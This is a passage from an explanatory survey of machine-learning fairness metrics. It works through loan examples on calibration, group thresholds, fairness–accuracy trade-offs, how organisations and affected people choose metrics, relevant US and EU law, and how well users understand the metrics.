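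Constraining that rate as well was even harder. When Jiang and Dobriban required true positive rates, precision and false omission rates to match within 0.10 on the income data, accuracy fell to 0.57 and the selection gap rose to 0.48. In Bell and colleagues' New York sample from the same survey, predicting a low income for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.58.

Smola and Smola find a similar pattern for methods that transform the data before training. Removing only some information about group membership can leave a useful signal, but a designer must give up more fairness to keep the same signal when the groups' base rates are further apart.

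### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a score calibrated within groups can also satisfy one constraint on errors, a relaxed form of equalized odds. The groups can have equal average scores among good payers, equal average scores among defaulters, or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error. If base rates differ, satisfying a second constraint requires perfect prediction.

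Their method makes the score worse for the group it serves better. For a random share α of that group, it replaces each person's score with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated. Suppose good payers average 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Calibration then fixes the averages for defaulters at 0.2 and 0.1. To bring group A's good payers down to 0.6, the lender solves

0.8(1 − α) + 0.5α = 0.6,

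which gives α = 2/3.

| Average score | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good payers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Defaulters | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The lender has thrown away the scores of two thirds of group A, and nobody in group B is better off. The gap among defaulters has grown from 0.1 to 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues themselves call the method unsatisfactory, because chance decides whose scores are thrown away. But they prove that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors if the original scores can't be improved.

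Sometimes there is no solution. To equalise the defaulters' averages instead, the lender would have to raise group B's average from 0.1 to 0.2. That is the group's base rate, so the lender would have to withhold every score in group B. If group A's defaulters averaged more than 0.2, even withholding every score in group B wouldn't equalise the averages.

Pleiss and colleagues reached this limit with COMPAS. To give white defendants who didn't reoffend the same average score as black defendants who didn't reoffend, they would have had to make the scores for white defendants worse than giving everyone the base rate. On the Adult census data, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. Only the heart disease data needed little change, because the weighted sum of error rates was already similar for middle-aged and older people.

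*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) gets around the proof by dropping the assumption that the scores can't be improved. It gives each group an information budget, so a designer can collect more facts where they are needed instead of discarding scores at random. With the same budget, this produced substantially fewer errors for both groups than random discarding did. However, applicants from one group could have to supply more documents to get a loan.

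A score can also be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the exact condition. A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with cut-off c if, in each group, precision is at least c and more than a fraction 1 − c of the refused applicants would default.

The lender's original decisions, which have equal error rates, meet this condition at a cut-off of 0.5. Precision is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Among refused applicants, 80% in group A and 94% in group B would default. If each approved applicant's score is their group's precision, and each refused applicant's score is their group's false omission rate, the scores are calibrated and lead to the same decisions. But this lender's costs require a cut-off of 0.8, and group B's precision is far below that. The reconciliation therefore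 depends on the cost of mistakes, and it doesn't change the gap in precision between the groups.

### A threshold for each group

Raising a group's threshold usually raises its precision and lowers its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. A designer who sets a separate threshold for each group can therefore equalise many of these measures across groups, one at a time.

PAIR's What-If Tool chooses thresholds automatically under five strategies: a single threshold for everyone, separate group thresholds, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy. For demographic parity, the software tries each threshold from 0 to 1 for one group, finds the thresholds that bring the other groups' selection rates closest to the first group's, and keeps the set with the fewest errors.

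To see what these strategies do, suppose the lender's 200 applicants have the following scores. (The scores overstate the chance of repayment, so they only serve to rank people.)

| Score | Group A: would repay, would default | Group B: would repay, would default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 27, 5 | 10, 4 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 13, 5 | 6, 12 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 6, 14 | 2, 16 |
| Below 0.70 | 4, 26 | 2, 48 |

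The next table considers only thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Each cell gives group A first.

| Strategy | Thresholds | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.80, 0.80 | 50%, 32% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 40 |
| Group thresholds with the fewest errors | 0.80, 0.90 | 50%, 14% | 80%, 50% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 71% | 34 |
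| Demographic parity with the fewest errors | 0.90, 0.80 | 32%, 32% | 54%, 80% | 10%, 20% | 84%, 50% | 48 |
| Demographic parity by approving more of B | 0.80, 0.70 | 50%, 50% | 80%, 90% | 20%, 40% | 80%, 36% | 54 |

Equal opportunity and equal accuracy both give the first row here, because the original model already satisfies them.

Group thresholds don't necessarily help the disadvantaged group. PAIR introduces them as a remedy for past bias, with an example in which a man needs a score of 0.6 to get a loan and a woman needs only 0.3. But a lender that picks each group's threshold to minimise errors makes the rule stricter for group B, and half of that group's good payers are refused loans. The software reaches demographic parity by refusing 18 more people in group A, 13 of whom would have repaid, without approving anyone new in group B.

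*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which applied Fairlearn's version of this method in eight evaluations, found a similar result with real loan data. One model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Demographic parity brought the ratio to 0.97, but by raising the share flagged in every quartile from under 4% to about 40%, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Some of this rise came from a change in objective, because the original model used the default threshold and the adjusted one maximised the average of its accuracy among borrowers who defaulted and its accuracy among those who didn't.

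Across the eight evaluations, the method narrowed the selection gap in nine of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, or 13 of 14 after excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records. It widened the gap in three of the four cases where the gap had been below 0.05. The results also depend on which data the designer uses to choose the thresholds. For one model of student results, thresholds chosen on the training data widened the gap from 0.24 to 0.36, while thresholds chosen on held-out data reduced it to 0.01.

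The Philadelphia Fed considers a lower credit-score requirement for people in low- and moderate-income areas, who have less access to credit even when lenders use more sophisticated models. It finds that such thresholds can make access more equal among creditworthy applicants but are associated with costs for both lenders and borrowers. A loan that ends in default can hurt the person who received it, so approving more applicants from a group doesn't always benefit its members.

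### The objection to using the attribute

Separate thresholds mean that two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their sex or race. Many people consider that discrimination, whatever its effect on group averages, and US law often treats it as such. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so thresholds of 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women would generally be illegal in ordinary US lending.

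Fairlearn's threshold method also needs each person's protected attribute at the time of the decision, and many organisations don't collect it. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that can estimate the attribute from other data and apply the threshold for the estimated group. This solves the data problem but hardly answers the objection, because applicants still face different thresholds based on their apparent group, and some are given the wrong threshold because their group was estimated incorrectly.

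Ignoring a protected attribute can also be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take sex into account because this made it more accurate. Using an attribute to estimate risk correctly is easier to defend than using it to hold people with the same estimated risk to different standards. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that US law leaves more room for using race inside an algorithm than people usually assume, for example to decide which other traits the algorithm should rely on.

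### What fairness costs in accuracy

If a designer has already found the most accurate available decision rule, adding a fairness constraint can't improve accuracy, because the constraint only removes rules from the list. If it removes every rule that ties for most accurate, accuracy must fall. These conclusions hold only if the people, the labels and the original list of rules stay the same.

Models in use are rarely the most accurate available, because training usually minimises log-loss, a penalty on the predicted probabilities. This allows apparent exceptions to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the threshold example, the single threshold makes 40 errors. Raising group B's threshold to 0.90 cuts this to 34 and shrinks the precision gap from 30 points to nine, though it opens a 30-point gap in true positive rates. Delaney and colleagues say that fairness improvements that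 don't seem to reduce accuracy are generally artefacts of starting with a model that isn't the most accurate.

The loss can also be very small. At the most accurate threshold, people on the borderline are about as likely to repay as to default, so approving a few more of them barely changes the number of errors. The loss grows as the threshold moves further from that point.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied four projects in which an agency could help only a limited number of people. They adjusted how many people from each group were on the list to be helped, so that it included the same share of those in need from every group. Precision barely fell. According to Bell and colleagues, Rodolfa and colleagues suspected that this was because the lists were short. The result concerns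 one fairness criterion, and doesn't show that meeting several would reduce precision as little.

More recent measurements vary widely. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) penalizes unfairness during training. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports the best available trade-offs among accuracy, group fairness and consistent decisions for similar people.

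| Source | Data | Change in fairness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* | COMPAS | Equalized odds gap from 0.242 to 0.130 | From 0.681 to 0.678 |
| Jiang and Dobriban | COMPAS | Selection gap from 0.28 to 0.06 | From 0.68 to 0.67 |
| *On the use of graph models* | Adult | Either kind of unfairness halved | Down 2% |
| *On the use of graph models* | COMPAS | Small improvements, for many solutions | Down by nearly 33% |
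| *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* | Law school records | Selection gap cut by 96% to 97% | Down by 0.010 to 0.159, depending on the model |

The first two rows show that a large loss for one criterion isn't inevitable on COMPAS, so the 33% loss probably comes more from the graph method than from the data. That method also had some solutions on COMPAS that improved group fairness by up to a third with almost no loss. The law school losses include the effect of the change of objective described earlier, so they don't reliably measure the loss due to fairness itself.

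*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, applied seven fairness methods to 136 combinations of datasets and protected attributes, training 5,440 models including the unadjusted ones. No method was consistently best, and many of the changes in fairness and performance were no larger than 0.01. Where a method did make a substantial difference, better fairness often came with worse predictions. A small average loss in performance can therefore mean that the methods did very little.

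These comparisons treat the recorded labels as correct. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list four good payers in group B as defaulters, and a fairness constraint leads the lender to approve those four. Measured accuracy falls because the records count the approvals as four errors, even though all four decisions are correct and real accuracy rises. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) make this argument in *Unlocking Fairness*. They added known amounts of bias to data and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the tension between fairness and accuracy disappeared when they evaluated the models against unbiased labels.

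However, a constraint on group rates doesn't identify which refused applicants were good payers. If the lender approves four real defaulters instead, its decisions become less accurate under either set of labels. The argument also requires evidence that the labels are biased in a particular direction, and it shouldn't be used to excuse every loss of accuracy.

Better data can improve both fairness and accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, says that a trade-off is inevitable if the most accurate model makes different errors across groups and nobody can improve it for the worst-off group. But it cites studies in which researchers improved both by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in existing data. Both approaches cost money, and neither is considered when models are compared on one fixed training dataset.

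### Which criteria matter

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of the conflict is harmless, because most of the criteria aren't requirements of fairness. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores which room a person is in and uses the best information anyone could have, so it's hard to see how its predictions could be unfair to the people in either room.

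Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance, while room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. The expected results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The program's scores are calibrated within each room, but it fails demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy. The impossibility theorems can't explain these failures, because the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for a fair prediction. His claim is about predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unjustly or make it in an unjust society.

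Corbett-Davies and Goel reach a similar conclusion statistically. Even when a score is accurate and everyone faces the same threshold, a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed among its members. A group with many people just above the threshold will have many false positives, while a group whose members nearly all have very low or very high risk will have few. They call this problem infra-marginality, because error rates average over people far from the decision margin.

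The loan example can show why an error rate may be a poor measure of how a lender treats a group. Suppose 80 more people from group B apply, all of them certain to default, and the lender refuses them all. Group B's false positive rate drops from 20% to 10%, though the lender has treated the original applicants exactly as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore favour estimating risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. How well this works depends on the quality of the estimates, and a lender that ignores useful information about one group can still produce calibrated scores.

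Hellman defends the use of error rates to assess fairness. Precision helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant with a given rating, but she argues that fairness is mainly about how institutions treat people, which depends on how they balance one kind of mistake against the other. She therefore focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, there were 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, but only 0.76 among white defendants. Mistakes about black defendants counted against them more often than in their favour, while the reverse was true for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of unfairness that calls for an explanation, not as proof.

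The same statistical objection applies to this ratio. In the loan example, it differs between the groups only because their base rates differ, so a difference in the ratio isn't enough by itself to show that an institution values one group's interests less.

*People Are Not Coins* (2022), by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, challenges Hedden's example. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit score describes how similar people behaved in the past. An applicant can reasonably complain about being judged by other people's records, especially if the data are less informative about their group. The paper argues that group criteria may therefore still matter for most predictions about people, even if they don't matter for coins.

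Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair. It gives much less support for dismissing them in a real case, because a lender doesn't know an applicant's true chance of repaying. If group B's error rates are worse, the lender could look for missing information about that group, check its labels, and plot the spread of scores in each group to see how much of the gap a common threshold would produce anyway.

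## How designers and organisations choose metrics

An organisation can choose a fairness metric by following a decision tree, by asking the software's users or the people its decisions affect, or by adopting a measure mentioned in law. Each method lets different people decide what fairness requires. Many of the practitioners interviewed used no method.

### Decision trees

Before Saleiro and colleagues released Aequitas, they asked data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on how they related to the problem being solved. The team then worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree, a chart that helps users choose a metric by answering questions about their project.

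One approach is to choose a metric based on how a decision affects people. This means focusing on false positives if an intervention is very expensive or could hurt someone, and on false negatives if it mostly helps people. Each kind of error can be measured by two rates, which divide the same number of errors by different totals. Users who care only about who gets selected can compare selection rates instead.

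The following results show group B's rate divided by group A's for each possible answer in the loan example. A common setting in Aequitas accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25.

| Answer | Metric | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share approved matters | Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Loans can hurt; look at approved applicants | False discovery rate | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
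| Loans can hurt; look at people who would default | False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Loans help; look at refused applicants | False omission rate | 20% | 6% | 0.29 |
| Loans help; look at people who would repay | False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Two of the five answers find no disparity, two find that group B is worse off, and one finds that group A is.

Deciding whether a loan helps or hurts requires a value judgement, which is easy to miss because the question sounds factual. Both answers are true, since a loan helps a borrower who repays, but a borrower who defaults can lose their home, and this lender loses $400 on each default. Someone who answers "helps" has decided that refusing a good payer is a more serious mistake than lending to someone who defaults.

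The guidance also works for models that predict default instead of repayment. The intervention is then a refusal, which hurts people, so the advice is to look at false positives, which here are good payers the bank refused. The advice stays the same as long as everyone agrees that getting the loan is the good outcome.

This approach works less well when places are scarce. Saleiro and colleagues looked at the false omission rate for the city programme, which was meant to help people and had 150 places, but the rate mostly reflected the groups' base rates. The false negative rate would have been no better. If a programme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 1% in another, the false negative rates are 98% and 99%. These look almost equal, although people in need in the first group were twice as likely to get help.

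The Fairness Compass, by Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki of the insurer AXA, is a decision tree for choosing a fairness metric. Its questions include whether a policy requires affirmative action, whether the groups have equal base rates, whether reliable true labels exist, and whether precision or recall matters more.

A lender with no affirmative action policy would answer "no" to the first question. That is accurate, but it treats the lack of a decision about such a policy as a decision not to have one. For the question about base rates, a real bank could only estimate them rather than look them up, and it would have to decide whether a difference that its own interest rates helped to create should count as a real difference between the groups.

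If the lender accepts the base rates and the labels, it must then choose between precision and recall. Prioritising precision means using predictive parity, which the lender fails by 30 points, while prioritising recall means using equal opportunity, which it passes exactly. The lender's accountant and a refused applicant would probably choose differently, and there is no way to determine from the data which of them is right.

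Decision trees are still useful for narrowing a long list of metrics and spotting those that need labels the organisation doesn't have. They also leave a record of the answers, which a regulator or an applicant could challenge. An organisation that records only the final metric loses most of that benefit.

### Asking the people who use the tool

Nakao and colleagues designed FairHIL after workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at the Italian bank. The two groups met separately, each for two hours in September 2020 and again that November. In the first workshop, they examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications, each with 26 features, and discussed how they would check the decisions for unfairness.

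The data scientists preferred group metrics and expected a fairness tool to offer many of them. The loan officers agreed that young people and foreigners could be at a disadvantage, but they talked more about individual applicants, above all whether each could afford the loan. One loan officer asked why an applicant who could afford a loan should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare.

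The prototype by Nakao and colleagues let data scientists choose from five fairness metrics. It showed loan officers only the difference in selection rates, because the researchers wanted a simple screen for people who had struggled in the workshops with terms such as "precision". That metric does not account for whether applicants can afford a loan, which the loan officers had said they cared about. Other parts of the prototype came closer to their concerns by letting users compare similar applications and build their own measure from the recorded features.

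Seventeen of the bank's staff tried the prototype in one-hour sessions. Seven of the nine data scientists and four of the eight loan officers said they would use that builder. The data scientists wanted to add metrics that were missing from the menu, while the loan officers wanted to calculate affordability and accept everyone who met the standard, regardless of their other characteristics.

A custom metric can itself be unfair, and Nakao and colleagues note that someone would have to define affordability fairly. Suppose two applicants want the same loan and each has $500 a month to spare, but the bank charges people in group B more interest. The monthly repayments are $480 for the applicant from group A and $520 for the applicant from group B. Only the applicant from group A can afford the loan, because of the difference in the bank's interest rates.

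The evaluation also showed that people's stated preferences don't always predict what they will use. Data scientists had avoided individual fairness in the workshops, but all nine in the evaluation said they would use the screen for comparing applications, as did six of the loan officers.

The prototype offered five metrics and left users to choose among them. Both professions, especially the data scientists, asked for more help with that choice. The evidence is limited to what staff at one bank said about the prototype. Nakao and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used it to find real unfairness, and no loan applicants took part.

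### Asking the people affected

Three studies led from the University of Glasgow asked potential credit applicants with no training in AI how fairness should be measured. *EARN Fairness* asked them to rank existing metrics and then negotiate a joint choice. *I think this is fair* also let them choose which features to protect, with a separate metric for each. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) helped them build criteria from scratch. All three studies used a simple credit model that was trained on the same German dataset and was right about 76% of the time.

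| Study | People | Most popular choices | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EARN Fairness* | 18 | Conditional demographic parity (first choice of 7), counterfactual fairness (6), consistency (5) | Nobody's first choice; third choice of two people |
| *I think this is fair* | 26 | Of 128 choices: counterfactual fairness 31, custom metrics 28, equal opportunity 20 | Never chosen |
| Luo and colleagues | 18 | Of 47 criteria: 18 rules about how the model uses features, 15 existing metrics | Part of at least three combined criteria |

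(In *EARN Fairness*, two people gave counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first place.)

According to *I think this is fair*, experts usually check this dataset for differences by age, gender and sometimes foreign-worker status, and often apply the same metric to each. They tend to favour group metrics that are easy to calculate or have some basis in law, and demographic parity is among the most common. The study's participants, by contrast, protected an average of about six features each, and 20 of the 26 used different metrics for different features. Fifteen protected telephone ownership, which no discrimination law covers, because they thought it should not affect anyone's credit.

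Participants in *EARN Fairness* often had sensible reasons for the metrics they chose. Those who chose conditional demographic parity wanted to compare applicants with similar jobs or savings, so that a difference in circumstances wouldn't look like discrimination. Those who chose consistency liked being able to compare themselves with people of the same standing, though five participants worried that the definition of similarity could be biased.

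The popularity of counterfactual fairness needs more caution, because *I think this is fair* defines it as getting the same result when one feature changes and all the others stay the same. This is the simple column test, not the causal criterion of Kusner and colleagues. One participant in *EARN Fairness* noticed that changing the protected features made little difference to the model's predictions, even though there was a clear gap between age groups. The 31 choices show that people want irrelevant facts to have no influence, but a bank could satisfy the metric they chose by deleting a column, even if its model used other features to much the same effect.

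The totals also count choices rather than people, so a participant who protected 11 features had far more weight than one who protected a single feature. The study left four of its 30 participants out of the analysis because they judged fairness by whether the model used the right information to assess who could afford a loan, rather than by its results for different groups. Affordability was also the loan officers' main concern at the Italian bank. Excluding these four made the remaining answers easier to compare, but it removed a view that seems common among people who think about lending.

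Luo and colleagues allowed participants to express such views, and rules about how the model works became the largest category. Ten of the 18 rules barred the model from using certain features. One participant banned gender, foreign-worker status and telephone. The other eight rules set conditions on how much each feature could count, for example that credit history should matter most.

Participants came up with some new outcome metrics that a specialist might have written. One compared foreign and non-foreign workers who had bad credit and had asked for short loans, and required the model to make the same share of mistakes in favour of each group. Three people separately came up with the false negative rate, which the researchers had not shown them, though they applied it to everyone together instead of comparing groups.

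Some of these rules would be hard to rely on. Banning a feature has the same weakness as deleting a column. A rule that credit history must have a larger weight than savings can depend on the units, because in a model of this kind the weight on savings becomes a thousand times larger if the bank records savings in thousands of euros instead of single euros. The bank would first have to put all the features on a common scale.

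The prototype could not express the most common kind of rule that people wanted, a ban on using a feature, so the researchers had to write code for those rules during the sessions. A designer who had relied on the published literature about metrics would probably have left out the same kind of rule.

When people disagree, someone also has to combine their preferences. *EARN Fairness* divided its participants into three teams and required each team to reach a unanimous result.

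| Team | How it negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voted to shorten the list, then split three against three | Conditional demographic parity for subgroups first; counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
| 2 | Took turns to explain, changed nobody's mind, then compromised | Conditional demographic parity for subgroups first; then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | Debated, with two people leading the opposing sides | Counterfactual fairness first; then conditional demographic parity for subgroups |

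All three teams resolved the conflict by keeping both sides' metrics. This is a reasonable way to reach agreement in an hour, but it doesn't settle what the bank should do when improving one metric makes another worse. A few people dominated the third team's discussion, so its unanimity may partly reflect who argued most confidently.

The three studies agree closely on demographic parity, but they aren't independent. They share several authors, a dataset and a type of model, and they recruited partly through university channels. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 recruits had a degree. No participant was applying for a real loan, and people who have just been refused one might choose differently. The studies do show that experts' first choice of metric can be one that almost nobody else would pick.

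Participants also set tight limits on unfairness. In *EARN Fairness*, they tolerated differences between groups of about nine percentage points on average. Both that study and *I think this is fair* describe their participants' limits as stricter than the 20% that US law supposedly allows. That comparison mixes a difference with a ratio. Approval rates of 10% and 4% are within a nine-point limit, but their ratio is 0.4, far below the legal rule of thumb of 0.8.

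### What the law asks for

The 20% comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

The guidelines did not make 0.8 a boundary between fair and unfair. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on very few people. An employer whose test had an adverse impact could also defend the test by showing that it was related to the job.

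Fairlearn's user guide argues that machine learning developers often misapply the four-fifths rule by calculating the ratio of selection rates and calling the model fair if it reaches 0.8. The rule was a rough way to spot possible discrimination in US employment, and the number has no special meaning for a medical model or in another country. *EARN Fairness*, for example, describes 0.8 as a pivotal fairness threshold under US law, although its study of credit decisions took place in Scotland and used German data. Aequitas also lets users apply the same limits to error rates, which the original rule did not cover.

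New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is unusual because it prescribes a calculation. Employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check them every year and must publish a summary of the results. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

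impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

Some tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above it, the women's impact ratio is 0.67.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss disparities among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, nearly all of them could be men even though men and women are equally likely to score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. Like any comparison of selection rates, the ratio also can't show whether the tool rejects a larger share of good candidates in one group than in another. The law requires employers to publish the ratio, but it sets no minimum and doesn't require them to change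 a tool with a low one.

Federal policy in the United States has moved away from such comparisons. Disparate impact is the legal principle that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this principle in Executive Order 14281. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the principle from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Workers can therefore still sue on that basis, and the order doesn't affect state and city laws such as New York's. Employers still have reason to calculate the ratio, though they have less reason than before to expect a federal investigation if it is low.

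The EU's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and document the metrics they used to test for discriminatory effects. The Act does not specify which metrics to use or how large a gap is acceptable. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, European lenders and employers remain subject to existing discrimination law, which doesn't prescribe a metric either.

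Legal departments can seldom tell designers which fairness metric to use. Where the law specifies one, as in New York, it uses selection rates, which an auditor can compute without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. Most participants in the Glasgow studies wanted a metric other than selection rates.

### What practitioners do

Often, nobody chooses a fairness metric. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build, study or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. They asked which metrics each person used to check whether a system met its fairness requirements. The paper reports counts of the answers in two places, and the counts differ.

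| How the interviewees checked fairness | Count in the main results | Count in the list of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit fairness metrics | 3 | 2 |
| Little or no evaluation | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy, F1 or similar measures | 11 | 16 |

Both columns total 26, so the difference is in how the researchers classified some answers. This changes which of the two weaker practices was more common, but in both columns at most three people used a metric designed to measure fairness.

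F1 is a single score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Across all 200 loan applicants, the lender's model has an F1 of 0.74 and an accuracy of 80%, but these overall figures don't show how it performs for each group. F1 is 0.80 for group A and 0.62 for group B, so the model works less well for B, though F1 doesn't show whether the cause is bad loans or wrongful refusals. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so even calculating it separately wouldn't reveal the problem. One interviewee nevertheless said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair".

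Twelve of the interviewees defined fairness in terms of balanced, accurate or representative data. The most common way of promoting it was to rebalance the training set, and eleven interviewees had no technique for promoting it. Rebalancing can help, but someone still has to compare the groups' results afterwards to know whether it did.

A data science manager used Fairlearn to examine demographic parity, equalized odds, calibration and individual fairness, and discussed the results by gender, age and region in planning meetings. The manager said that fairness would lose priority unless it was an explicit product requirement.

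When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. One computer vision developer reported no trade-off because the project had no fairness requirement.

Boufaied and colleagues did not mention fairness when they recruited participants, so they were less likely to attract only people already keen on the subject. But the sample is small, and some participants worked on subjects such as remote sensing or wireless communication, where comparing groups of people may not have been relevant. The figures are therefore not evidence of how often banks or employers neglect fairness metrics. To find that out, researchers would need to interview people whose models make decisions about loans or jobs, and check what those people measured as well as what they remember measuring.

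## What users understand from the metrics they are shown

People who choose a fairness metric, or read one on a dashboard, need to know what it measures. Researchers who study non-experts' views of fairness have seldom tested whether participants understand this. *I think this is fair* notes that most of them did not show participants the logic of the metrics and instead inferred their preferences, which could distort the answers.

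### Written explanations

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people could follow plain-language explanations of fairness criteria. They presented each criterion as a rule a decision maker had to obey, then asked nine questions about it. One was whether the rule always let a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In the first survey, 147 adults read about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 of the nine questions right.

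The second survey assigned 349 people at random to one of four hiring rules. The average score was 53%. The last column below compares each rule with demographic parity, after allowing for education.

| Criterion | The rule in hiring | Questions scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Men and women get offers at the same rate | 7 | – |
| Equal false positive rates | Unqualified men and women are equally likely to get offers | 7 | −5 points |
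| Equalized odds | Qualified men and women are equally likely to get offers, and so are unqualified ones | 8 | −8 points |
| Equal false negative rates | Qualified men and women are equally likely to be refused | 4 | −11 points |

Only the 11-point difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even that comparison is shaky, because the researchers separately dropped questions for each rule that fitted poorly with the others. People who read about false negative rates therefore took a shorter and partly different test.

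Several participants in Saha and colleagues' study said they didn't understand why anyone would reject a qualified candidate. Equal false negative rates are the same thing as equal opportunity, so a designer could instead write that qualified men and women must have the same chance of an offer. That wording sounds easier to understand, but Saha and colleagues didn't test it.

People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. In the first survey, people who felt sure they could apply the rule tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39), but the second survey found no relationship between confidence and score. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness rather than only on the rule. They averaged fewer than five correct answers, compared with about seven for everyone else.

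People who disliked a rule understood it slightly better than people who liked it. Saha and colleagues worry that the people who understand a fairness metric least are the least likely to object to it. The correlation in the larger survey was only 0.11, though, so whether someone likes a rule is a poor predictor of how well they understand it.

Charts help people remember a definition, but there is less evidence that they help people understand it. In *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues taught the ratio of selection rates to business students and analysed the results of 382 who weren't studying computer science. One version of the lesson used text and pictures of confusion matrices, another added a chart of the metric, and the third let students change the numbers and see the chart update. Both chart versions improved scores on simple recall questions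 by about 13 points more than text did. Scores on harder questions about what the metric meant were low in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

Only 16 of the 122 students with the interactive version changed any numbers. Most people may therefore not use the interactive features, and the experiment can't show whether they help those who do.

### Practitioners trying toolkits

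Professionals have trouble with fairness tools too, although the evidence comes from observation and interviews rather than comprehension tests. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson et al., 2021) studied 20 machine learning practitioners as they used toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, but the practitioners thought the presentation of the results needed much improvement. This is worrying because a poorly explained number can do more damage when people act on it.

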